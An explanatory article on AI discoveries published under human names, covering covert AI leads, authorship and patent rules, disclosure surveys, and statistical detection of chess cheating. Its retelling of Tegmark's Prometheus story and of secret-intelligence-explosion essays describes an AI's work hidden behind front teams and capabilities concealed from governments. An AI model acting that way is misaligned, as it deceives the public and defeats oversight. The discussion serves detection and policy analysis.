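# AI-generated scientific and engineering breakthroughs released under human names

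## What it means to publish AI discoveries under human names

AI systems now prove theorems, propose drug molecules and design materials, and whoever runs such a system decides whose name goes on the result. A company, government or research group could credit the work to its own scientists in a journal article, patent application or product launch. Outsiders would then see what looked like a human discovery, perhaps a surprisingly good one, and would have to judge from the discovery and its circumstances whether an AI had made it.

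An AI contribution to a discovery is hidden when the AI did a substantial part of the work and the people credited with the discovery do not disclose it. Openly credited AI work is not hidden, however much the AI did. The mathematician Levent Alpöge thanked "my other close friend fable", an AI model, when announcing in July 2026 that the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed, was false, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Ordinary use of AI as a tool does not count as a hidden contribution either. Scientific American's *'Sensational' proof topples decades-old geometry problem* reports that three mathematicians proved a 1995 conjecture by Michel Talagrand about shapes in many dimensions with "only a tiny assist from AI", and the proof would still have been theirs if they had never mentioned the assist.

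"Substantial" has no precise definition. One workable reading is that an AI's contribution is substantial if the discovery would not survive without it. A construction that the whole proof depends on would qualify, but a polished abstract or some tidied code would not. Much real work falls in between. If a chemist picks one molecule from a model's list of forty and then spends a year making it work, fair-minded people could disagree about whether the model's contribution was substantial.

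### Three explanations for one discovery

An observer who suspects a hidden AI contribution has to distinguish between human work, undisclosed use of public AI, and undisclosed use of an AI stronger than the public frontier. The public frontier is the set of most capable models that outsiders can use at a given date.

Undisclosed use of public AI mainly raises a question about the authors' honesty. It is little evidence of the state of the technology, since any competitor could rent the same model. If the AI was stronger than public ones, far more people have reason to care, because the discovery may be evidence of a covert lead, meaning that someone secretly has an AI much stronger than the best publicly known one. Outsiders can follow the progress of a released model by using it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can't do this with a model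 kept inside a company, so governments and the public may prepare for weaker systems than the ones that exist. A discovery is one of the few products of a secret AI that its owner must release to benefit from.

A strong result does not prove a covert lead, however, because an AI can be beyond the public frontier without being secret. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" in a risk report. The model is apparently more powerful than Anthropic's best released model, and the company does not plan to release it. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it is widening dangerously fast. An observer who finds work that no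 public model could have done must therefore still ask whether one of the known unreleased models did it.

### The Omega team

MIT professor Max Tegmark gave the fullest statement of the scenario in a fictional story from his book *Life 3.0*, which Nautilus published separately as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). The Omega team, a group inside a technology company, secretly builds an AI called Prometheus whose chief skill is programming better AI. It redesigns itself several times in a day. The team has it do small online tasks for money and then make animated films. A media company with no visible tie to the team claims to buy the films from independent producers in faraway towns.

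Prometheus next turns to technology, working out new physical effects and manufacturing techniques and writing them up as research reports. The Omegas hire many first-rate scientists and engineers at several sites and give them the reports, pretending that researchers at the other sites wrote them. The engineers test the techniques, come to understand them and build with them. Prometheus already has the next steps, so the pace depends on how quickly people can learn, and it orders the work to help them learn quickly. Within two years the Omegas have better computer hardware than any built before, which they keep for their own use.

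The world notices a technology boom. A South Korean start-up launches a battery that stores twice as much energy as a laptop battery at half the mass. A Finnish firm sells a cheap solar panel with double the efficiency of its best competitor, and a German company announces a wire that superconducts at room temperature. Firms in Boston and California begin mid-stage trials of a weight-loss drug and a cancer drug. People talk of a golden age for science. Proxies file the patents for Prometheus's inventions. The Omegas control all these firms through intermediaries, and lawyers keep that control hidden.

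The start-ups in the story are front teams, meaning people or companies named as the source of work that an AI did elsewhere. The engineers are in effect front teams too, but they don't know it. If an observer questioned them, their answers would be sincere but wrong. Their notebooks would record real experiments, but not how anyone came up with the idea.

The story is no evidence that such a thing could happen, since the secret holds because Tegmark needs it to. He also gives Prometheus abilities so far beyond human ones that engineering takes almost no trial and error. The story is more useful for the signs that outsiders can still see. Unrelated industries advance rapidly at the same time, and investment firms find that their once-profitable trading algorithms have stopped working. The media company's success also leads suspicious outsiders to speculate about strong AI. The Omegas counter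 this speculation with spokespeople, cover stories and real screenwriters who know nothing about Prometheus.

### Reasons to hide and reasons to announce

The Omegas hid Prometheus because they believed that powerful governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to shut the project down or steal its code. That fear alone was a reason to release nothing, but they released inventions because they wanted money and, later, power. A real case would also need one motive for keeping the AI secret and another for releasing its work. Existing arguments about secret AI cover the first motive much more fully.

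*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, describes a period when AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every field that matters. Its author thinks a company might hide this from rivals, who would otherwise redouble their efforts, and from a government that might slow the company down, close it or nationalise it. The company might also worry that a hostile state would steal the system and catch up. Its own government might want secrecy too, for national security.

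Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, add a commercial reason. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers. A system that could do their work might earn its owner more by improving the next system than by answering customers' questions, and selling access to it would give competitors the same help. They argue that companies may stop releasing or discussing their best systems if the first to build a generally superhuman AI stands to take the whole market.

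None of this requires a theorem or a drug to carry a person's name. The essay comes closest to that scenario when it discusses money. The author estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case, and suggests that a secretive company could raise money by selling weaker models or competing directly in industries where intellectual labour pays exceptionally well, such as quantitative finance. Selling drugs or batteries would also raise money. An owner who wants patents has a further reason to name a person, because patent law in most countries recognises only human inventors.

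Credit is the more common motive, and the computer scientist William Gasarch tested intuitions about it with two invented cases in Computational Complexity's *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026). In the first, Alice, Bob and Carol work for a mathematics laboratory and solve an open problem with an AI that does all the hard work. They claim that the AI did little, because they expect to get more grant money that way. In the second, an AI company hires the three to solve a problem, and after they solve it, the company announces that its AI did, to attract attention and funding. Someone who only wants to read the proof may not mind either lie, but funders have more reason to object.

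The grant-seekers understate what AI did rather than deny using it. This still hides part of the AI's contribution, so a line thanking a model in a paper does not prove that its role was fully disclosed. Gasarch calls the three fools for hiding what the AI did. A funder may dislike the lie, he argues, but a team that can use AI so well could probably produce more results. That seems right only as long as the funder needs the team. If a model that anyone can rent did all the hard work, the funder may begin to question the purpose of the grant.

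When a company passes off human work as its AI's, people who believe it would overrate what AI can do and then be too quick to suspect AI behind other people's work. People can dispute credit even when nobody hides the AI's role. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged the company had learned of his progress with Alpöge on a related problem and adopted their method. OpenAI denied that the pair's work had influenced its own. Both sides drew on an approach that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed.

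Gasarch's scenarios also include two codebreakers at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, who make a breakthrough and cannot publish it. State secrecy of this kind normally means that nothing is published. It would lead to papers or products under human names only if the state also wanted the discovery used.

AI companies also have reasons to announce their work. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* offers three guesses about why they were not already building in secret in 2025. Some founders enjoy building in public. A well-known product makes hiring easier, since talented people like to work somewhere that others have heard of. And investors look at users and revenue, but a secret product can have little of either. The paper expects the first two reasons to weaken once AI can do more of the work, but is less sure about the third.

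### Whether a strong AI could stay secret

The same author considers several practical objections. Training a powerful model may require contact with customers. Foreign intelligence services would probably find out. Data centres and their power supply are hard to hide, and hundreds of employees would know. The author replies to the last objection that if AI systems do most of the work, few people need to know about it. AI workers cannot talk about it outside work, and their owner can monitor everything they write. An employee who did speak out might not convince anyone, because the public has heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. A reader responded that a whistleblower would need to bring proof, such as the research the model had produced.

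The author notes that data-centre machines serving customers look much like those running a secret research effort. Stix and colleagues argue that a company could pull ahead even without new machines. Their rough calculation uses an estimate that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so the same performance takes a third of the computing a year later. If an internal AI raised that factor to nine, efficiency after *t* years would be 9^*t* times its starting value instead of 3^*t*. Solving 9^*t* = 3 gives *t* = ½, so the company would make a year's ordinary progress in six months and, after twelve months, be a year ahead of a rival that started level.

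A one-year lead is long in this field but still falls far short of Prometheus. Stix and colleagues expect each improved system to speed up work on the next, which would widen the gap faster than a constant factor of nine would. How much faster is unknown, and the factor of nine is itself an assumption. The past leads they found are modest. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared.

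The essay called a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Part of that worry has since proved justified, as companies now keep their strongest models internal for a time and may never release some of them. But they have not stayed silent about them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal model "significantly more capable" than the company's public one, and says one reason for announcing it is that the world should know how fast AI is moving. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Computational Complexity (2026) called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. OpenAI has also published a leading mathematician's praise for another result from its internal model, alongside an offer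 of free access for academic researchers.

AI laboratories usually advertise such discoveries, so one that published them under human names would be departing from its own practice and giving up publicity that its competitors value. This makes concealment less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a successfully hidden contribution would not appear in anyone's count. It also applies mostly to companies that sell AI. A drug maker or a defence ministry with a strong system of its own has no subscriptions to sell and much less to gain from telling anyone about it.

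## What authors and inventors must disclose, and what they do disclose

An observer can start with the names on a discovery and any statement about the use of AI, since both are public, but neither proves much. Journals and patent offices require human names even when an AI did most of the work, and many authors with nothing to hide never mention AI.

### Why an AI cannot be an author

Journals expect an author to answer for a paper as well as take credit for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules medical journals widely follow, sets four conditions. An author must have contributed substantially to the work's design or data, helped write or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for its accuracy and integrity. An AI could arguably meet the first two conditions, but it cannot meet the last, because nobody can discipline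 it or hold it to a promise. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. According to *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, a summary by the publishing-services company Enago, the section bars AI authors for this reason.

The five biggest academic publishers also allow AI assistance but require human authors. As Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) put it in *Project Rachel*, an AI therefore cannot be an author "even if it does 99% of the work". A publication record is weak evidence even that the named person exists. The three researchers invented an AI researcher called Rachel So, gave her a Google Scholar profile and posted more than ten AI-written papers under her name on an ordinary website. Although every paper carried a notice that she was an AI, a bachelor's thesis cited her, and a computer science journal invited her to review a submission, apparently without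 noticing that she was an AI.

Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, have similar rules. Since 2023, the largest, arXiv, has required authors to report significant use of text-generating AI, according to Library Learning Space (2023). It refuses AI authors because a program can neither take responsibility for a paper nor agree to the site's terms. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) confirmed in October that authors may still use AI as a tool. In May 2026, arXiv also announced a one-year ban for authors who post AI output they have not checked. Proof would include references to papers that do not exist and a chatbot's remarks left in the text, according to The Next Web. Because the ban punishes carelessness, a team that reads its paper before posting it is unlikely to be banned, even if an AI came up with every idea in it.

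openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) sets out eight principles for the biology and medicine preprint servers. Authors must be verifiable human beings with an affiliation and must have intellectual input into the interpretation of the work, but none of the principles requires them to disclose AI use. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, requires human authors for its 2027 meeting to disclose any substantive use of AI, though not copy-editing, and to submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining their paper.

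Under all these rules, an author list identifies who is accountable for a paper rather than who thought of it, so the list can be entirely correct even when an AI supplied the central idea.

### Who can be an inventor

Patent applications must name the inventor, whom US courts define as someone who conceived the invention. Conceiving it means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Building or testing it afterwards is not enough.

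The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a drinks container and an emergency light and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be a human being, because the Patent Act calls inventors "individuals". The judges did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with an AI's help.

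In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance for judging whether a person had contributed significantly to an invention made with AI. It used a test that courts apply to human co-inventors. The office withdrew this guidance in November 2025. The replacement treats AI as an instrument, like laboratory equipment or a database, and applies the ordinary rule that whoever conceived the invention is the inventor. The co-inventor test now applies only when several people took part.

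Thaler also lost in Britain and at the European Patent Office, but both rulings suggested that other applicants might be able to name themselves as inventors. The UK Supreme Court decided in December 2023 that only a natural person can be an inventor, but added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had called himself the inventor and DABUS a highly sophisticated tool. The European office's Legal Board of Appeal ruled in 2021 that an inventor needs legal capacity, but said it knew of no case law that would stop the owner or user of a machine like DABUS from naming himself. The European office does not check whether applicants have named the right inventor.

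Thaler told these patent offices that his machine was the inventor, and he got no patent from them. Someone who used the same machine but named themselves as the inventor would probably have had a better chance.

### One molecule, two chemists

Suppose Anna, a chemist, asks a company's AI for a molecule that blocks an enzyme involved in cancer, and the AI supplies a structure and a recipe for making it. Ben follows the recipe and shows that the molecule shrinks tumours in mice.

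In US law, conceiving a new compound normally means having in mind both its structure and a way to make it. Anna had only a goal and Ben had only instructions, so the company probably couldn't properly name either of them as an inventor. The 2025 guidance does not settle the matter, because calling the AI an instrument doesn't establish which person had the idea. The company might argue that Anna conceived the molecule when she read the output and understood its value, but a court could reasonably reply that she had recognised the idea, not conceived it.

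If Ben then replaces part of the molecule to make it less toxic, he has a good claim to have invented the new version. Chemists usually modify an early drug candidate several times, so a company could often honestly name a human inventor on the final patent even if most of the ideas came from the AI.

A US patent application normally requires each named inventor to sign a declaration that they believe they are an original inventor. The standard form has no question about AI. A wilfully false declaration is a crime punishable by a fine or up to five years in prison. Applicants must also tell the patent office anything they know that is material to its decision, and a court can refuse to enforce a patent whose owner deliberately deceived the office. Even an honest mistake about the inventor can make a patent invalid. The owner can usually correct the mistake by naming the right person, but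 not if only the AI conceived the invention, because then no person qualifies as the inventor.

These risks grow with the drug's success. A rival that wants to sell a copy has a strong reason to challenge the patent, and in court it can demand the company's documents.

Publishing a paper about the molecule would be much easier. Anna and Ben could both qualify as authors, and ICMJE's rules would require them to describe how they used AI. But the franker their description, the more it would help anyone challenging the patent. A company that wants both a paper and a patent therefore has a motive to describe the AI's role vaguely in the paper, even if anyone can rent the model it used. As a result, observers can learn almost nothing about who or what had the idea from a human inventor's name on a patent.

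### What authors disclose in practice

Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, wanted to know how many of his colleagues were using AI and how they reported it. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), he checked every new arXiv paper in two fields from 14 to 18 September 2026, including papers cross-listed from other fields, for a statement about AI. He checked 152 papers by about 300 authors.

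| Field | Papers | No statement | No AI used | AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | AI used for the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical analysis | 76 | 42 | 2 | 4 | 28 |
| Representation theory | 76 | 43 | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| Both | 152 | 85 (55.9%) | 6 (3.9%) | 8 (5.3%) | 53 (34.9%) |

De Bie thinks the 34.9% probably understates how many authors used AI for their mathematics. If the authors who reported such use were truthful, the share is at least that high. If authors also used AI this way in every paper without a statement, the share would be 138 out of 152, or 91%. Of the 67 papers with a statement, 53 reported mathematical use, but that proportion is not a reliable guide to the rest, because authors who had used AI had more reason to write a statement. De Bie's category also ranges from exploring ideas to proving theorems, so in many of the 53 papers AI may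 have contributed much less than a substantial part of the discovery.

He emailed every paper's authors, asking for a statement if the paper had none, and had received 33 replies by the time he wrote. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their paper, which suggests they had not thought to include one. Some refused to name the model they had used, and a few replies were AI-generated.

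Journals in general show far less disclosure. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) summarises results from He and Bu (2026), who found that about 70% of the journals they analysed had a policy on AI. Only about 0.1% of the full papers they examined from 2023 onwards disclosed any use, although statistical indicators pointed to much wider use. Estimates of this kind usually rest on changes in vocabulary, so they are good evidence that authors fail to report AI writing, but they can't show how many fail to report an AI's discovery.

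Computer scientists disclose AI use more often, though mostly for minor tasks. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) used a language model to find and classify statements about AI use in papers from two conferences, and checked samples of the results by hand. They found statements in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and in 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. At ICLR, 96.5% of the statements mentioned editing the paper and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data.

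The pair also asked 109 computer scientists which uses of AI authors should disclose. Generating synthetic data, developing theories and proposing hypotheses ranked highest, and editing ranked near the bottom. Authors may disclose editing so often because they mostly use AI for it, and perhaps also because they find it the least embarrassing use to admit.

Ninety-five ICLR submissions contained the same statement, word for word, that AI had polished the language and had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. Mohapatra and Pruthi at first suspected shared authors, but the papers had none in common. An AI-text detector flagged the statement itself as AI-written. The statement may be true of some of the 95 papers, but a reader can learn hardly anything about any one of them from its presence.

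Authors also have ordinary reasons not to disclose their use of AI. *The Disclosure Tax*, an essay on the website of the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, describes colleagues who use AI every day and recommend it to others but hesitate to mention it in a paper. Nobody rewards them for disclosing it, and a sceptical referee may take "AI-assisted" to mean "AI-generated". Each author would rather someone else disclosed first. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* adds that reviewers get no guidance on how to interpret an AI statement and tend to penalise authors who provide one. An author could therefore leave out a trivial use of AI for the same reason as a large one.

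### The case for compulsory disclosure

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. The issue became urgent for him when he served on the committee that chose papers for SODA 2027, a top conference on algorithms. He writes in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that the conference received about 50% more submissions than expected, and that at least 12 of the 42 papers he had to review were poor and relied heavily on AI.

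Six of the 12 submissions were obviously bad. The others were harder to catch, and one got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but not the empty proofs further on. Another team admitted that an AI had written their entire submission and that they had never read it. They were testing whether such papers could get past human referees, and planned to use the referees' comments to train their system.

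SODA already required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer calls the rule too vague to be useful in practice. Authors who broke it rarely faced consequences, and few of those who tried to comply gave enough detail to help a reviewer. He wants a stricter rule, and he wants researchers to treat disclosure as part of the research rather than a chore. The *Leiden Declaration*, a statement of principles that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, also calls for disclosure, Sloman reported in June 2026 in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts goes further in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*. She argues that a line crediting a model with three lemmas only distributes credit, and she wants a full methods section that could fill a page.

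One objection to disclosure is that a proof is right or wrong whoever found it. The Washington University essay points out that mathematicians do not usually report which algebra software checked a calculation, or which colleague helped in conversation. This is a fair point about whether to believe a theorem. It is less persuasive about the workload of referees, who at SODA had too little time to find out that some proofs were empty. It also doesn't help an observer who wants to know where the proof came from.

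Others worry that disclosure could lead to unfair treatment. In a discussion among contributors to mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, one participant warned that putting AI-assisted contributions at a disadvantage would create bad incentives (Lean community, 2025). A maintainer still wanted to know about heavy AI use, since it changes what reviewers look for. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that authors who disclose using AI for translation may reveal that English is not their first language, and reviewers may hold that against them.

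The most important objection to the rule is that nobody can enforce it against a careful liar. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that arXiv could police even invented references at scale, though these leave visible traces. A more detailed form would fix the vagueness Kretschmer complains of, but would do little to stop a company that had already decided to hide its use of AI.

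### How much a missing statement should count

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. For a missing AI statement, it is how often hidden AI work lacks a statement divided by how often human work lacks one.

The first probability cannot exceed 1. It is probably a little lower, because some people who hide an AI's contribution will write a false denial or admit only to language editing. De Bie's figures give a rough idea of the second. Fourteen of his papers had a statement but reported no AI in the mathematics. If *s* is the share of the 85 silent papers that did use AI for the mathematics, then 85(1 − *s*) silent papers were human work, and the likelihood ratio is at most

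(14 + 85(1 − *s*)) / (85(1 − *s*)).

If none of the papers without a statement had this kind of AI help, the ratio is about 1.2. If half of them did, it is 1.3. It reaches 1.8 only if 80% did, which would mean AI helped with the mathematics in four-fifths of all the papers De Bie looked at. About 1.3 is therefore a sensible ratio for a missing statement in mathematics, and an observer would need a special reason to go as high as 2. Someone who had put the chance of a hidden AI contribution at 10% should raise it to about 13%.

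In most other fields the ratio is even closer to 1. He and Bu found that only one paper in a thousand discloses any AI use, so nearly all human work lacks a statement too. A missing statement does not help to distinguish undisclosed use of public AI from undisclosed use of something stronger in any field, because the statement is missing in both cases.

An explicit denial that AI was involved is slightly more informative than silence. People who neglected to mention an AI would probably not write a false sentence about it, so a denial makes careless omission less likely. It is weak evidence against a deliberate plan to hide an AI's role, because the planners would write the same denial. An unwitting front team, like the engineers in Tegmark's story, would write it in good faith.

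Compulsory statements would change these figures. De Bie reports that the publisher Springer told the editors of one journal it would require a statement with every new submission by the end of 2026. If almost every honest author complies, a missing statement will be unusual enough to justify asking why. A team determined to hide its use of AI will lie on the form, but others could later disprove that specific written claim with a notebook, a computing log or a former colleague's account.

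## How chess detects hidden computer help

Since author lists and AI statements reveal little, an observer has to examine the work itself. Chess organisers have faced this problem for about twenty years. Chess programs, called engines, play far better than any human, and a player who secretly consults one is passing off its moves as their own. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and a strong chess player, developed the best-known test for such help. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) pays him to monitor tournaments, and in 2022 his was the only method it approved, according to Time.

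### A false alarm in 2006

During the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, accused Topalov's opponent, Vladimir Kramnik, of taking moves from the chess engine Fritz 9. As evidence, Danailov gave "coincidence statistics" on how often Kramnik's moves matched the engine's, including a figure of 87% for the second game. ChessBase published the statistics in *Silvio Danailov accuses Kramnik of using Fritz 9* (2006).

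Regan repeated the comparison and got 85%, so the count was nearly right. But he points out on his web page *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess* that 25 of the 46 moves were basically forced. Every alternative was clearly worse, so a strong player would have found them without help. The other 21 moves showed no pattern of agreement. Regan concluded that the statistics gave no real evidence of cheating, though they could not prove Kramnik's innocence either.

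A fixed limit on agreement would fail for the same reason. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at a tournament in Montreal in 1979, long before engines were good enough to help either of them. Regan (2013), in *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, found that Tal's moves agreed with a modern engine 61.6% of the time, the highest rate in the tournament, and Karpov's 49.9%, the lowest. About half of this gap came from the positions they faced, for which Regan's model predicted 56.8% agreement for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov.

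### From a position to a z-score

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) sets out the basic method. An engine gives every legal move in a position a value, measured in pawns. The difference *δ*ᵢ is how far the value of move *i* falls short of the best move's. Regan and Haworth scale these differences to count for less when one side is well ahead, because players then care less about them.

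Two numbers describe the player's skill. Sensitivity, *s*, is small for someone who notices slight differences between moves, and consistency, *c*, is large for someone who rarely makes a serious mistake. Regan takes both from the player's Elo rating, the standard measure of strength based on past results. He finds the values for each rating by fitting the model to thousands of moves by players at that level.

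The model then gives each move a probability. If *p*₁ is the probability of the best move, the probability of move *i* is

*p*ᵢ = *p*₁^*k*ᵢ, where *k*ᵢ = exp[(*δ*ᵢ / *s*)^*c*].

The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes *p*₁. Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the second and third are worse than the best by 0.025 and 0.1. For a player with *s* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, roughly the values for a rating of 2,400, the exponents are 1.65 and 2.72. The three moves then have probabilities of about 51%, 33% and 16%. If both alternatives were worse by 1.0, the best move's probability would rise to about 89%, so finding it would be little evidence of computer help.

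Regan adds up these probabilities over all the positions a player faced. If *p*₁,ₜ is the probability of the engine's first choice in position *t*, then the expected number of matches *E* and its standard deviation *σ* are

*E* = Σ *p*₁,ₜ and *σ* = √[Σ *p*₁,ₜ(1 − *p*₁,ₜ)].

A player who actually matched the engine *M* times has a z-score, or distance from expectation in standard deviations, of

*z* = (*M* − *E*) / *σ*.

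If a player has a 0.55 probability of matching the engine's move in each of 200 positions, the expected number of matches is 110 and the standard deviation is about 7. A player with 138 matches would have a z-score of about 4.

The formula for *σ* treats every move as a separate decision, although players often follow a plan for several moves. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, therefore lowers his z-scores by 10 to 15%, which would bring this one down to about 3.5. He also leaves out the opening moves, which players often know by heart. He then runs the test on millions of artificial performances assembled from real games to check that the scores follow the normal bell curve. He calculates a second z-score from the size of the player's errors, since someone can play very well without choosing the engine's top-ranked move.

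The full analysis takes hours per game, so officials start with a quick screening test that compares players with the average for their rating. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system*, writes that when a high screening score leads to a full test, the test most often shows that the player's positions were unusually forcing. The score then often falls into the normal range.

### The Intrinsic Performance Rating

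Regan can also run the model in reverse, to estimate how strong a player someone must be to choose the moves they did. He calls the answer an Intrinsic Performance Rating. He fits *s* and *c* to the moves themselves, ignoring the player's official rating, and calculates the average error that a player with those values would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games. Everyone in effect sits the same exam. In the version he describes in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), a linear formula turns the average error into a rating:

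rating = 3571 − 15413 × average error.

An average error of 0.06 corresponds to a rating of 2,646, which is grandmaster strength. The estimate is rough even for a whole tournament. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) estimates Karpov's rating at Montreal as 2,625, plus or minus 155 points.

The two measures can differ, as they did for the French grandmaster Sébastien Feller, who won a gold medal at the 2010 Chess Olympiad. An accomplice later confessed to helping him cheat on most moves of four games, though Feller denied it. Regan found an intrinsic rating of 3,240 for the 71 moves in question, well above that of any human player, and 2,547 for Feller's other five games. Yet Feller matched the engine on only 71.8% of the 71 moves, against an expected 60.1%. About one honest performance in 70 would reach the resulting z-score of 2.18. The z-score for the size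 of his errors was higher, at 3.37. Regan mentions a rumour that the pair used a different engine from the one in his test, which could explain the low matching score.

### How high a score should be

Honest players reach a z-score of 4 less than once in 30,000 performances, but this doesn't mean the odds are more than 30,000 to 1 that a player with that score cheated.

| z-score | Frequency in honest play | Expected number in 100,000 honest performances |
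|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 2,275 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 135 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,486,914 | 0.03 |

FIDE's prize-giving events produce nearly 100,000 performances a year, according to Regan. If officials punished everyone with a z-score above 4, they would punish about three innocent players a year. With a threshold of 5, they would punish about one every 35 years. Regan therefore asks for a z-score of about 5 when there is no other evidence. If an official has found a phone on the player, a score of 2.5 can be important, because very few honest players both carry a phone and play that well. One of FIDE's directors told Time that, as of 2022, it had never punished anyone on statistics alone.

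The right threshold also depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person. At the lower rate, 100,000 performances would include ten by cheats. Even if all ten scored above 4, about three of the thirteen players above that line would be innocent. Online, where Regan estimates that 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 players cheat, the same number of performances would include at least 1,000 by cheats, while the number of innocent players scoring above 4 would still be about three.

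Regan argues that these odds would hold even if the test caught only a tenth of cheats. This is hard to accept, because the number of honest players scoring above 4 stays the same however many cheats the test misses. If it caught only a tenth, in-person players above that score would include one cheat for every three honest players. Applying the method to science therefore requires knowing how often it detects real cases as well as how often it raises false alarms.

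Testing one player many times can produce false alarms, just as testing many players once can. In *Littlewood's Law* (2013), Regan imagines a professional who has never cheated and has played 150 tournaments. The player should do well enough in one or two of them to look like a 1-in-100 event. An accuser who picks the four most suspicious games from a nine-game tournament is also running many tests, perhaps without realising it.

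A group of results can be suspicious even when no single one is. Regan considers a tournament of 500 players in which three have z-scores of 3.54, a level that one honest player in 5,000 reaches. He combines the three into one score of 6.13, with odds of a billion to one against it arising by chance. That overstates the evidence, because the three are the highest scorers out of 500. But among 500 honest players, an average of only 0.1 would score that high, and the chance of three or more doing so is about 1 in 6,500. Officials would have good reason to think that someone had cheated, but would not know who.

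### Niemann and later accusations

In September 2022, the world champion Magnus Carlsen lost to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, at a tournament in St. Louis and hinted that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted to cheating online at 12 and 16 but denied cheating since. Amateurs ran his games through chess engines and declared him guilty.

ChessBase (2022) reported that Regan had analysed all of Niemann's games from the previous two years, online and in person, and found no reason to suspect him. At one tournament that had drawn particular suspicion, Niemann had played almost exactly as well as his rating predicted, while his opponents had played worse than usual. Two weeks later, Chess.com published a report alleging that he had cheated in more than a hundred online games. According to Time, Regan largely endorsed this report. Chess.com could also use data that Regan's model leaves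 out, such as how long players took over each move and whether they switched to another window. Regan said his own result did not exonerate Niemann. Niemann sued Carlsen and Chess.com for $100 million, and both his lawsuit and Chess.com's report cited Regan.

Statistics wrongly made Kramnik look suspicious in 2006, and he later made accusations of his own. In November 2023 he suggested that Hikaru Nakamura's score of 45½ out of 46 in online games was too improbable to have been achieved honestly. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, call this a textbook case of treating a rare result as proof of guilt. Chess.com had produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. A player who plays thousands of games, mostly against weaker opponents, will have some remarkable streaks.

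In July 2026 FIDE announced that its ethics commission had banned Kramnik for two years, with one year suspended, over public accusations against David Navara, the late Daniel Naroditsky and other players. The commission did not rule on whether his statistical method worked, because he had not fully disclosed it. Kramnik said he would appeal (Brown, 2026, *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating*).

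### Help at a few critical moments

Regan's test is weakest when a player uses an engine for only a few moves. A nine-game tournament gives about 270 moves to test. If the player has a 0.55 chance of matching the engine's best move each time, the number of matches has a standard deviation of about 8. Using the engine once per game adds at most nine matches, which raises the z-score by at most about 1. Using it three times per game could raise the z-score by about 3. This fits the rule of thumb Regan gave Time, that he could catch someone who cheated three times a game over nine games but might miss someone who cheated only once or twice a game.

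Even a little computer help can decide a chess game. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two equally weak engines play each other, with a much stronger engine sometimes choosing moves for one side. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as ½, that side averaged 0.51 without help, and about 0.71 with one well-timed move per game and 0.82 with two. People might gain less or more than weak engines do, but the experiment shows that the benefit of help can grow much faster than the evidence for it.

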